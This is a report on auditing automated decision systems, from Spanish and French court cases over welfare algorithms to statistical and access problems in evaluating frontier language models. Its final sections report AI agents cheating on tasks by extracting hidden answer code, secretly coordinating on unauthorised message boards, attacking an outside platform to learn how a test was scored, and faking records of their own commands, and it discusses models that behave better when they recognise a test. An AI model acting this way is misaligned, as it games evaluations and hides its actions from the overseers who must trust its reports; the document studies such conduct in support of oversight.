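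Civio, a non-profit newsroom that campaigns for transparency, requested the code in 2018 after BOSCO turned away eligible applicants. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reports that only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries were getting the discount, while the previous government had expected 2.5 million. Civio blamed the software, a complicated procedure and poor information about rejections, but the totals do not show how much each contributed.

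The dispute produced evidence long before a final judgment. In February 2019 Spain's transparency council told the ministry to release BOSCO's technical specification, its test results and other documents on how it worked, but not the code. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* includes the ministry's functional analysis and use cases, along with legal filings and Civio's questions for the author of a government security report.

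Two courts then sided with the ministry, in 2021 and 2024. They relied on a report by the official whose unit ran BOSCO. He warned that attackers could study the code for unknown weaknesses and gain access to records of applicants' disabilities or of violence against them. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) notes that he also warned that attackers might mine cryptocurrencies.

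Spain's supreme court, the Tribunal Supremo, reversed those decisions on 11 September 2025. Its *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) held that the state had to weigh the specific risk of disclosure against the public interest, a step the lower court had skipped. The judges could not reopen the lower courts' findings of fact, so they did not dispute that disclosure could make weaknesses more dangerous. But the government's own experts had described this as a risk of disclosing any program's code. The judges reasoned that if a general risk were enough, the public could never obtain source code and the right of access would mean nothing.

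The judges added that openness can also improve security, because outsiders find flaws and officials who expect scrutiny take more care. They pointed out that the government had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app. The code Civio wanted contained no personal data, and BOSCO performed one narrow task.

The court agreed that the state owned the intellectual property rights to BOSCO. But those rights exist mainly to reward creators and let them recover their investment, and the state had built the program because the law required it, not to compete in a market. The court suggested that a confidentiality duty or a signed promise of limited use could reduce any remaining risk, though strict confidentiality could prevent an auditor from publishing the lines of code that prove a fault. The argument about the purpose of these rights would carry less weight against a company that sells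 its software.

The Tribunal Supremo also found that a description of the program was not enough, because only the code would let Civio check exactly whether the program followed the law. It gave weight to the lack of an independent authority supervising such programs and to the fact that an automated error is repeated in many cases.

A UK tribunal had accepted as common sense that disclosure helps fraudsters, while the Spanish judges wanted to see a risk specific to BOSCO. The rulings differ partly because the conditions for the electricity discount are already public, so BOSCO's code would teach applicants little about how to cheat. An agency that wants to hide the exact threshold of a risk score can still argue that BOSCO is a different case.

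Civio (2025) welcomed the ruling as "a giant step towards algorithmic transparency", but the government did not hand over the code that year. In its management report for 2025, Civio made enforcing the judgment one of its aims for 2026. Such delays are common in Spain. Civio found 324 transparency rulings that central government had failed to obey between 2015 and March 2025, and another 942 at regional and local level.

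In El Derecho's *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo*, the legal scholar Susana de la Sierra Morón notes that the case concerned access to information, not the lawfulness of individual rejections. Even prompt disclosure would therefore not have given anyone a discount. Because an electricity company applies the discount, people whom BOSCO wrongly rejects have to complain through consumer protection procedures, without knowing why they were rejected.

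Court decisions about individuals can serve as data. Civio analysed 250 rulings on prison leave to explain a table of risk variables that Spanish prisons have used since 1993 without updating it. It also built a simulator of the calculation. The rulings are a good source on how officials use the table, but they cover only prisoners whose cases reached a court, so they are poor evidence of how the table affects prisoners in general.

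### The French case against the CNAF

The challenge to the French family benefits agency goes further than the Spanish case because the claimants want the Conseil d'État to end the scoring. Fifteen organisations filed the case, no. 498440, in October 2024. They had asked the agency's director to abolish the scoring and received no answer, which French administrative law treats as a refusal. In their original application, which the social workers' association ANAS has put online, they challenge this implied refusal of 16 September 2024.

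The coalition had grown to 25 organisations by January 2026, according to La Quadrature du Net (2026). It wants the French judges to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose reading of EU law would guide courts in every member state.

Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A government agency may make such decisions only under certain conditions, for example if a law authorises them and protects the people affected. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

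The CNAF replies that its score is not a decision, because only an administrative act counts as one, and that inspectors do not see the scores. In a brief of 30 January 2026, La Quadrature du Net and its allies answer that the meaning of "decision" in EU law does not depend on French legal categories. They also point out that inspectors receive their lists sorted by score and check almost every file in the top 1 percent, which is good evidence that the score largely determines who gets checked.

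The claimants also argue that if the score had no significant effect on whom inspectors check, it would be useless, and processing millions of people's data for it would be unlawful. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a score can strongly affect which file an inspector opens without the inspection significantly affecting the person. The dispute therefore depends on how serious the effects of an inspection are. The Hague court had already held that a SyRI risk report significantly affected a person's private life, but its ruling does not bind French judges.

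Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. The claimants rely on the CNAF's own study of who got the highest scores, which the agency now calls unreliable. The CNAF wrote in its January brief that its targeting tends "by construction" to affect low-income households more than better-off ones, though it selects households with no income less often. It argued that any other method would put pressure on different groups.

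La Quadrature du Net and its allies treat that sentence as a confession, because French law also prohibits discrimination based on economic vulnerability. The agency can no longer easily deny that the model affects poorer households more, but its admission does not settle whether the difference is justified. The claimants argue that the agency must prove its scoring effective, since data protection law requires whoever processes the data to show that they do so lawfully.

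**Direct discrimination.** An agency discriminates directly when it treats someone worse because of a protected characteristic. The claimants object to variables such as having a child over 19, which raises the score, because they regard them as part of family situation, a protected characteristic. The CNAF answers that it needs these facts to calculate benefits. The claimants accept that use but reply that choosing whom to investigate is a separate purpose. They are right that needing a fact to calculate benefits does not justify using it to select people for investigation. However, their test for worse treatment, an odds ratio above 1, depends on which reference category the modeller chose.

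The Défenseur des droits sent the court its opinion in October 2025. According to the claimants, it agreed with them that no legitimate aim justified the over-representation of protected groups. The opinion matters because the ombudsman is independent of both sides, but it does not bind the judges. Recovering money paid by mistake is plainly a legitimate aim, and the Hague court accepted fraud control as one in SyRI. The agency's case is weaker on whether it needs this particular model to recover the money.

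The agency undermined its own case for secrecy by publishing the code of its new model five days before its January brief. In that brief, it defended keeping the current code secret and did not mention the publication. The coalition expected a hearing in the spring, but the case was still pending in April.

### How the burden of proof shifts

Claimants normally have to prove their case, but EU equality law shifts the burden of proof in discrimination cases because the defendant usually holds the evidence. Under the directive on racial and ethnic equality, for example, the claimant must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The defendant must then prove that there was none, for instance by justifying the difference. The Dutch equality body relied on this shift in the burden of proof in the childcare benefits affair. The French law on which the CNAF case relies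 has a similar rule and covers more grounds, including family situation.

The EU court applied this logic to an opaque system in 1989. Women at the Danish company Danfoss earned less on average than men, but employees could not tell how the company calculated individual pay supplements. The court held that when a pay system completely lacks transparency, women need only show that they earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, without identifying which part of the formula causes the gap. The employer must then prove that it does not discriminate.

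In the *Meister* case of 2012, the same court ruled that a rejected job applicant had no right to see the file of the person the company hired. But judges could count the company's refusal to disclose anything as one of the facts suggesting discrimination, though such a refusal is rarely enough on its own.

These rules make partial audits more useful in court than as science. The Swedish journalists did not know why the model flagged women more often, but their counts would probably support a presumption of discrimination, and the agency would then have to explain the gap. In Denmark, Amnesty had a plausible account of how a model might disadvantage migrants, but it had no flag rates. A court might well find that evidence insufficient, even if it also considered the agency's refusals.

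Shifting the burden of proof to the agency can also bring out new evidence. To justify its model, the CNAF would need figures that outsiders don't have, showing that a high score is about as reliable for single parents as for others, or that less burdensome checks would find far fewer overpayments. The agency is contesting the first step by calling its own study unreliable. If it wins there, it won't have to justify the model.

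The special rule applies only to discrimination, but the claimants in The Hague and Madrid benefited from other laws that require the state to justify itself.

| Claim | What the claimant shows | What the state must then show |
|---|---|---|
| SyRI: private life | The system intrudes on private life | The intrusion is necessary and proportionate |
| BOSCO: access to records | The code is a public record | An exemption applies and outweighs the interest in access |
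| CNAF: discrimination | Facts suggest that a protected group is worse off | The difference has a lawful justification |

A state that loses at the second step has failed to justify its system, but this doesn't prove that the system made many mistakes. A model that was accurate for every group could still violate Article 22 if no law properly authorised it, and judges could uphold a less accurate model that had a sound legal basis.

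### Judgments about models no longer in use

The supreme court ruled nearly seven years after Civio complained to the transparency council. In France, the agency replaced its model 15 months after the case began. A referral to the EU court would usually add more than a year, and the agency could retrain its model again in that time.

The replacement left a gap in the evidence. The court has to judge the director's refusal to end the scoring, but the claimants had coefficients only from versions earlier and later than the one in use at the time of that refusal. For that version, they have to rely mainly on the agency's study of who got high scores, so their claim of indirect discrimination is better documented than their claim of direct discrimination.

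In Sweden, the benefits agency ended the data protection authority's inquiry by withdrawing its model. The French case is harder to end this way, because the claimants, La Quadrature du Net and its allies, challenge the decision to score people at all rather than one version of the formula. In January 2026 they also added a fallback request. If the judges find nothing wrong with the original refusal, the claimants want them to end the scoring from the start of January 2026, the month the new model came into use. A 2021 ruling allows the Conseil d'État to repeal a regulation that was lawful at first but became unlawful when circumstances changed.

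## Testing frontier models through their outputs

Journalists spent more than a year obtaining Rotterdam's model before they could test how it scored people, but anyone who pays for an account can start testing most frontier models within minutes. The developer does not have to approve the test, and the auditor chooses the questions.

A model's replies only show how it responds to prompts the auditor has thought of. The Swedish records showed what a model had done to real applicants, which an auditor cannot learn from any number of test prompts.

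### Prompts that differ in one trait

Rotterdam's method of scoring the same people twice also works on language models. The auditor writes two prompts that differ in only one trait and compares the replies. Economists tested employers the same way long before, by sending out identical fictitious résumés under names typical of white or Black Americans.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models this way. For each of 6,006 American job postings, they wrote four pairs of candidates who were identical except for the name, for a total of 24,024 pairs. They asked each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to give a single candidate a phone interview.

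Only pairs with different answers reveal a preference. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, said yes to only the white-sounding name in 953 pairs and to only the Black-sounding name in 443. The gap in callback rates is

$$\Delta = \frac{953 - 443}{24{,}024} = 2.12 \text{ percentage points}$$

If names made no difference, these 1,396 pairs should split like coin tosses, with about 698 on each side, give or take 37. The actual split is far outside that range.

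None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white-sounding names. Nine significantly favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points, though two of those results were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but the evidence for the older generation is limited because GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model from 2023.

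In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and medical triage to five recent models. The models rated applicants one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked applicants four at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. Without that correction, 36 tests at the usual 5 percent level would produce about two false alarms even if no difference existed.

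A null result is useful only if the test could have detected a disparity. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore planted artificial disparities in some of the rankings. They recovered a large disparity almost exactly, but could not reliably distinguish one a fifth that size from zero.

In the same study, being listed first helped a candidate about twice as much as the largest demographic effect, although the difference could be due to chance. An auditor who always listed white applicants first could mistake the effect of order for racial bias.

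They also nearly missed a mistake in a rerun of part of the hiring test with reworded instructions. The rerun had accidentally attached Black-sounding names to weaker applications, so the names seemed to lower ratings by 0.32 standard deviations. On the same applications, the difference was 0.01.

Other audits have found bias in different directions. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) lists several, including one with 750,000 prompts in which models favoured white women's names. The audits used different models, prompts and measures, so one result does not refute another.

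A name is also a weaker signal than a column in Rotterdam's file. It can suggest social class as well as race, and a model may not respond to either. The pain management paper cites research in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone. An audit that changes only names would miss that bias.

### How many prompts an auditor needs

Suppose a model flags one group at a rate of $p_1$ and another at a rate of $p_2$. To detect the difference, an auditor needs about this many cases in each group:

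$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 10 and 15 percent, the formula gives $7.85 \times 0.2175 / 0.0025$, or about 680 cases per group.

The number rises quickly when the behaviour is rarer, even if one group still faces 1.5 times the other's rate.

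| Rate in group A | Rate in group B | Cases needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 680 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 78,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.015% | 785,000 |

An auditor needs fewer cases with paired prompts than with unrelated applications, because differences between applications cancel out within each pair. If the two answers differ in a share $d$ of pairs and the gap in callback rates is $\Delta$, the auditor needs about $7.85\,(d - \Delta^2)/\Delta^2$ independent pairs. For GPT-3.5-turbo, $d$ was 5.8 percent, so about 1,000 pairs would have been enough. With unrelated applications and a callback rate near one half, the same gap would have required about 8,700 applications per group.

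Severe failures are a different problem, because the auditor hopes to see none at all. If a model fails at a rate of $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A thousand trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 0.3 percent. Ruling out rates above one in a million takes about three million such trials, and estimating a rate that low takes even more. *SCARCE* (2026) puts the requirement for plain sampling at about $100/p$ trials, where $p$ is the failure rate, which would be 100 million trials for a rate of one in a million.

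Even a one-in-a-million failure would happen often in a popular product. People query language models billions of times a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), and every billion queries would produce about 1,000 such failures. For some prompts in that study, harmful replies appeared only after 10,000 or more attempts.

The $3/n$ rule also assumes that the trials are independent, but repeated runs of the same prompt are not. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that a small set of prompts caused most failures. If one prompt in 10,000 makes a model fail half the time, the model fails once in 20,000 replies on average. An auditor who picks 100 prompts at random and runs each 1,000 times has a 99 percent chance of missing every bad prompt. The auditor would then see 100,000 clean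 replies and wrongly conclude that the failure rate is below one in 33,000. Using more prompts and running each one fewer times would reduce this risk.

Researchers have found more efficient ways to estimate how often rare failures occur, but these may require more than a model's text replies. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a method that deliberately makes failures more common, then calculates back to the normal rate. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. The method uses the probabilities a model assigns to each token, or piece of text, and how safety training changed those probabilities.

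An auditor who sees only a model's text replies can still look for severe failures by writing prompts designed to cause them. One success proves the failure is possible, which may be enough for a developer to fix it, but does not show how often the failure happens in ordinary use.

### The same prompt, a different answer

Rotterdam's model gave the same score every time it received the same data. A language model usually generates text partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and comply the next time. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single reply from the small model Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority result of 20 runs for 92.5 percent of prompts. With three runs, the figure rose to 95 percent.

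Auditors can deal with random variation by repeating their prompts, but the software around the model is harder to account for. Researchers usually test models through an API, a connection that lets a program send prompts and receive replies. But most of the public uses a chat website, where the company adds hidden instructions and may add tools such as web search.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent the same prompts to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chatbot websites. Scores on nine tests averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking did better than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8 percent against 91.5) but worse on the website (90.8 percent against 93.9). A buyer who wanted the less biased system would have chosen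 differently depending on which results they read.

The researchers tried to reproduce the website's behaviour through the API by adding copies of the hidden instructions that had circulated online and changing the API settings. Neither reliably closed the gap. They could not confirm that the website and the API used the same model, so some of the gap may come from a difference between models.

Some changes of format have little effect. When Vohra and Ravikiran had models submit decisions through a software function, as a company's hiring program might, the results barely changed. But an auditor can only learn whether the format matters for a particular product by testing that product. A company that uses a frontier model to screen applicants may add its own instructions and documents, which outsiders cannot see.

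### Which model answered

The journalists in Rotterdam had a file that stayed the same while they tested it, but an AI provider can change the model behind a product name at any time, or break it by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went unnoticed for weeks and, at their peak, degraded 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

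To find such changes, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, each of which is one model offered by one provider. They recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens in each reply. These probabilities fluctuate a little, but a lasting shift suggests something has changed. In just over four months the team found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When the team asked about earlier changes, two providers declined to give details and two others did not reply.

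Only about a quarter of the endpoints the team could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for AI models, return these probabilities. The 2026 study avoids the problem by searching for prompts where two words are almost equally likely to begin the model's answer. Even a slight change to the model can break the tie, so that one of the words stops appearing. Over 23 days, the researchers detected lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. One provider confirmed in its public change log that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

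Neither method shows what changed or whether the change affects fairness or safety. But both use few enough resources to run continuously, and an auditor could repeat the full audit whenever one of them flags a change.

A provider might also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests for this by measuring how unlikely each reply would be coming from the advertised model. With 200 replies, it detected a 10 percent substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 tests. In one of the others, it never detected that an older model of the same size had replaced the new one. The auditor must also have a copy of the advertised model, which rules out closed models such as Claude and GPT.

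The problem is worse with unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) traced 17 of them in the code behind 187 academic papers, and 11 of the 24 endpoints it tested failed an identity check. On a medical exam, Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84 percent through Google and about 37 percent through the resellers. Auditors can avoid this by buying access from the developer, if it sells in their country.

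Even when evaluators buy access from the developer, more than one model may handle their test. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent requests it considered risky to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also secretly degraded some answers about machine-learning research, which critics said could distort evaluations, according to WinBuzzer (2026). After a backlash, the company promised to tell users when this happened (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

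Switching from one model to another complicates an audit even when the switch is openly announced. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes a test in which Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the long tasks it was given, and Opus 4.8 took over partway through. The evaluators had to report separate results for the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone. Safety auditors are especially likely to have this problem because they ask about subjects that trigger a switch, such as hacking and biology.

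*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) discusses secure hardware that could prove which model produced a reply. Providers would have to install it, so outsiders cannot use it without their help.

### When auditors get different treatment

A company's terms of service may forbid the automated testing an audit needs. Wang and colleagues warn that such terms could stop others from repeating their work on chat websites. They also limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours to avoid burdening the providers. At that pace, three million trials would take almost seven years.

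In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators. HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, has since published a standard promise of legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith. CyberScoop reports that it builds on a US Justice Department policy against prosecuting good-faith security researchers. But the promise protects an auditor only if the developer adopts it. OpenAI (2026) has also started paying for reports of safety problems in its products. The payments suit someone who has found a serious failure better than someone who needs thousands of ordinary replies to calculate a rate.

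Some developers' terms put the secrecy of test questions at risk. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its private questions on Fable 5 because of Anthropic's data retention requirement. Once a developer has stored the questions, an evaluator can no longer be sure they are secret.

An auditor's account may also get different answers from an ordinary user's. OpenAI says that recent activity on an account can affect whether a request gets extra safety checks. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* mentions "account trust signals". An auditor who sends hundreds of questions about weapons will probably look suspicious, so the safeguards may appear stricter in the audit than they are for a first-time user. Spreading the questions over several accounts would reduce this effect, but may break the terms of service.

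A company could also deliberately change its answers to a regulator but not to other users, which *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) calls audit manipulation. The paper shows that a platform can easily fool an auditor who relies on a public dataset. Auditors therefore need some private questions with answers they already know.

Even if the company treats everyone alike, a model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is, or may be, in a test. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models what a request had been for, the models described 89 percent of undisguised audits as tests of fairness or bias, but only 2 percent of disguised ones.

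Recognising a test does not prove that a model changes its behaviour. In the undisguised audits, the models ranked identical applicants equally whether they differed in race or only in a hobby, so the ties do not show that the models were hiding a racial preference. But if a model does behave better in tests, clean results are worth less. Suppose it recognises a share $q$ of the trials and never fails in those. Only the remaining trials can reveal a failure, and the upper bound on its failure rate outside recognised tests becomes

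$$\frac{3}{n(1-q)}$$

With $q$ at 89 percent, 3,000 clean trials would rule out only failure rates above about 0.9 percent, rather than those above 0.1 percent. If the model recognised every test, auditors could learn nothing from clean results about its behaviour elsewhere.

Disguising the test helps, but auditors cannot be sure how much. When Vohra and Ravikiran offered "a test of fairness" as a multiple-choice answer, the models chose it for most of the disguised prompts, including those with no demographic difference to test. The question itself may have prompted that answer.

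### A random sample of real use

Sweden's benefits agency had checked about 1,000 randomly chosen claims, which gave the journalists their baseline. The closest equivalent for a frontier model would be a random sample of its users' requests over some period, with the replies labelled by reviewers who do not work for the developer. This would avoid most of the problems with artificial tests, because the prompts, accounts and tools would be those of real users.

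If reviewers found 100 failures in 10,000 randomly chosen conversations, they could estimate the failure rate at 1 percent, give or take 0.2 percentage points. But they would probably miss a failure that happens once in a million conversations. Auditors could therefore also examine conversations that the developer's safety filters had flagged, as in the other half of the Swedish data. The flagged cases would provide more examples of rare failures, and the random sample would show whether the filters often miss more common ones.

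Labelling would be harder than in Sweden. A caseworker can check whether a parent was at work on a given day, but reviewers may disagree about whether medical advice was dangerous, and the harm may come weeks later. At least two people should label each conversation separately so that auditors can see how often the labels differ. Conversations often don't include the user's sex or origin, so auditors might not be able to compare groups as the Swedish journalists did.

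The existing sources on real use all fall short of such a sample.

| Source | Who chooses the cases | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's usage report | The developer | Outsiders cannot check the sample or the labels |
| Donated conversations | The users who donate | Donors may differ from other users |
| Incident database | People who notice a harm and report it | Nobody knows how many similar uses went well |

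A developer's usage report can draw on far more conversations than any outsider has, but readers should treat it with the same caution as a benefits agency's test of its own model.

Researchers can label donated conversations themselves, but they see only what users choose to share. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) uses 553 donated conversations with the companion chatbots Replika and Character.AI. After the researchers removed fictional role play and very short exchanges, 145 were left. These can show how a chatbot responds to a vulnerable person, but not how often such exchanges happen.

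Collecting more conversations does not solve this. *Commercial Intent in Human-AI Conversations* (2026) examines 725,219 records from a data provider and warns that they are "not a verified census" of even that provider's conversations. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would be a better basis for estimating how common a behaviour is.

Incident databases have the same weakness as the anonymous tips in Rotterdam's training data, because they depend on who complains. They can alert auditors to a failure nobody had thought to test for. But if reports double in a year, that could be because the model got worse, more people are using it, or journalists are paying more attention.

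Researchers could build a small random sample without the developer's help by recruiting people at random and recording their conversations with their consent. Some people would decline, and those who took part might avoid sensitive subjects. To sample all use, auditors need the developer's logs, which they can get only if the developer agrees or a law requires it to share them.

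## Access that AI developers grant to external evaluators

AI developers have let a few external evaluators (outsiders who test their models or check their safety claims) see far more than a paying customer can. Some evaluators have tested models before release, read a model's unedited reasoning or worked in the company's offices. But usually no law required developers to grant this access, and they decided which evaluators to admit, what to show them and how much they could publish.

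According to Brundage and colleagues, as of December 2025 external evaluators usually worked under confidential contracts written for each evaluation, and some developers did not name their evaluators.

### What each level of access adds

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues set out what evaluators can do with different kinds of access.

| Access | What the evaluator gets | What it makes possible |
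|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Replies to chosen prompts | Standard tests, handwritten attacks, trial-and-error searches for failures |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Searches that use those probabilities as a guide |
| White-box | The parameters, the internal activity and the ability to retrain the model | Calculated attacks, study of the model's internal workings, tests for hidden abilities |
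| Outside-the-box | Documents, training data and the developer's own test results | Tracing a fault to its cause, testing what the developer missed |

With white-box access, an evaluator can calculate rather than guess which small changes to a prompt would push the model towards a harmful reply. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish that no human tester would think to type. An evaluator who can retrain the model can also learn what someone could do with a stolen copy. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but retraining on a small number of harmful examples can undo almost all of that training.

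Casper and colleagues also give the example of an evaluator who suspects that a model panders to users' politics. An evaluator who can only query the model has to look for pandering in its replies, but one with access to the internals can also check the model's internal activity for information about whether a user is conservative or liberal. If the evaluator finds none, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander. However, the evaluator may have looked in the wrong place, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

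Outsiders can get some of the benefits of access without the developer's permission. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by calculating an attack on an open model and then trying it on the closed ones. If such an attack fails, though, the evaluator can't tell whether the closed model is robust or just differs from the open one.

Cen and Alur point out that queries carry less risk than deeper access, but they do not settle when an auditor needs deeper access. An evaluator looking for a hidden ability has a stronger reason to examine a model's internals than one measuring a fairness gap.

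### Why developers limit access

AI developers have better reasons for secrecy than most welfare agencies do. A leaked risk score might help some people avoid an investigation, but anyone who steals a frontier model's parameters can run it without the company's safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies. Evaluators often need a version of the model with its safeguards switched off, which would be valuable to criminals. These companies also have competitors, unlike the Spanish state in the case of BOSCO.

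Evaluators can be a security risk too. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, and at the strictest level staff refer to unreleased models only by codename (METR, 2026).

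Casper and colleagues describe ways to reduce the risk of leaks. Evaluators can run their analyses on the developer's servers without being able to copy the parameters, or write tests on a mock model for the developer to run on the real one. With the second method, as in Amsterdam, the evaluator has to trust the numbers that come back. Evaluators can also work on the developer's premises, as international nuclear inspectors do at the sites they inspect. Casper and colleagues also point out that employees may leak more than auditors would, because rival companies try to hire them.

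Security justifies strict rules about where evaluators work and what they take with them, but it is a much weaker reason for a developer to control which questions evaluators ask or what they conclude.

### Four levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote outside audits (Fortune, 2026). He and his co-authors propose grading audits by how much a reader can rely on them.

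| Level | Typical duration | Main access | When the authors expected it to be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, the model's reasoning, some internal information | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of internals, safety documents, staff interviews, records of past incidents | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | Full model access, training data, the right to examine any system or decision | Possibly early 2027 |
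| 4, very high | Continuous | Unannounced inspections, tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the upper levels assumed large investments. At the first two levels, auditors can find a company's honest mistakes but are unlikely to detect deliberate deception. The Dutch tax administration gave a false denial even to the data protection authority, which had legal powers that no auditor at these levels would have.

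Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a sound finding about one model can mislead people about the rest. A developer runs many models at once, including research versions it never releases. It can also make a tested model riskier by giving it a new tool or relaxing a filter, without changing its parameters. An auditor who had approved only the released version would miss both the unreleased models and these later changes.

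### Testing before release

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested four models for attempts to sabotage safety research while they worked as research assistants in a simulated AI company (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). One was a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The institute could read the full chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, for the three Anthropic models but not for OpenAI's GPT-5.

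That difference makes the models harder to compare. If both models do the work honestly, testers can check whether the first considered sabotage or suspected it was being tested, but they can judge the second only by what it did. A developer that gives testers less access may therefore look better.

For METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI provided the final model, a version without safeguards, the raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR (2026) worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. METR understood this review as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions. But it told readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and asked them not to treat the test as formal oversight.

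Even with this access, METR could not reliably estimate the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours (plausible range 5 to 40) |
| Left out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
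| As success | Over 270 hours |

METR concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but it relied partly on test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

METR also saw some of the model's misbehaviour as reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported it, which suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. About two weeks later, agents in one of OpenAI's own tests attacked another company. OpenAI researchers then told METR that the models involved had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. METR had warned in June that nobody could check a company's monitoring through tests of this kind, because doing so requires deep access to internal systems. The attack bore out that warning, and it came mainly from a research model OpenAI never meant to release, which a pre-release test of GPT-5.6 Sol would not have covered.

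### Six days inside OpenAI

In the July test, ExploitGym, agents were asked to break into software through known flaws. They were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and received more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning.

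For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. No one could tell from a sample chosen that way how many agents used the message board without joining the attack. METR pointed out the gaps, and for the third visit OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, selected only by whether the agent had interacted with the main message board.

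METR then tested whether the file was complete. It picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked in its transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. It estimated that the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. An auditor of a welfare agency could similarly check whether people who have letters about an investigation also appear in the agency's list of flagged cases.

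Some problems had no equivalent in the welfare audits. The agents had researched how to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked commands. METR found only small, obvious fakes but could not rule out more convincing ones.

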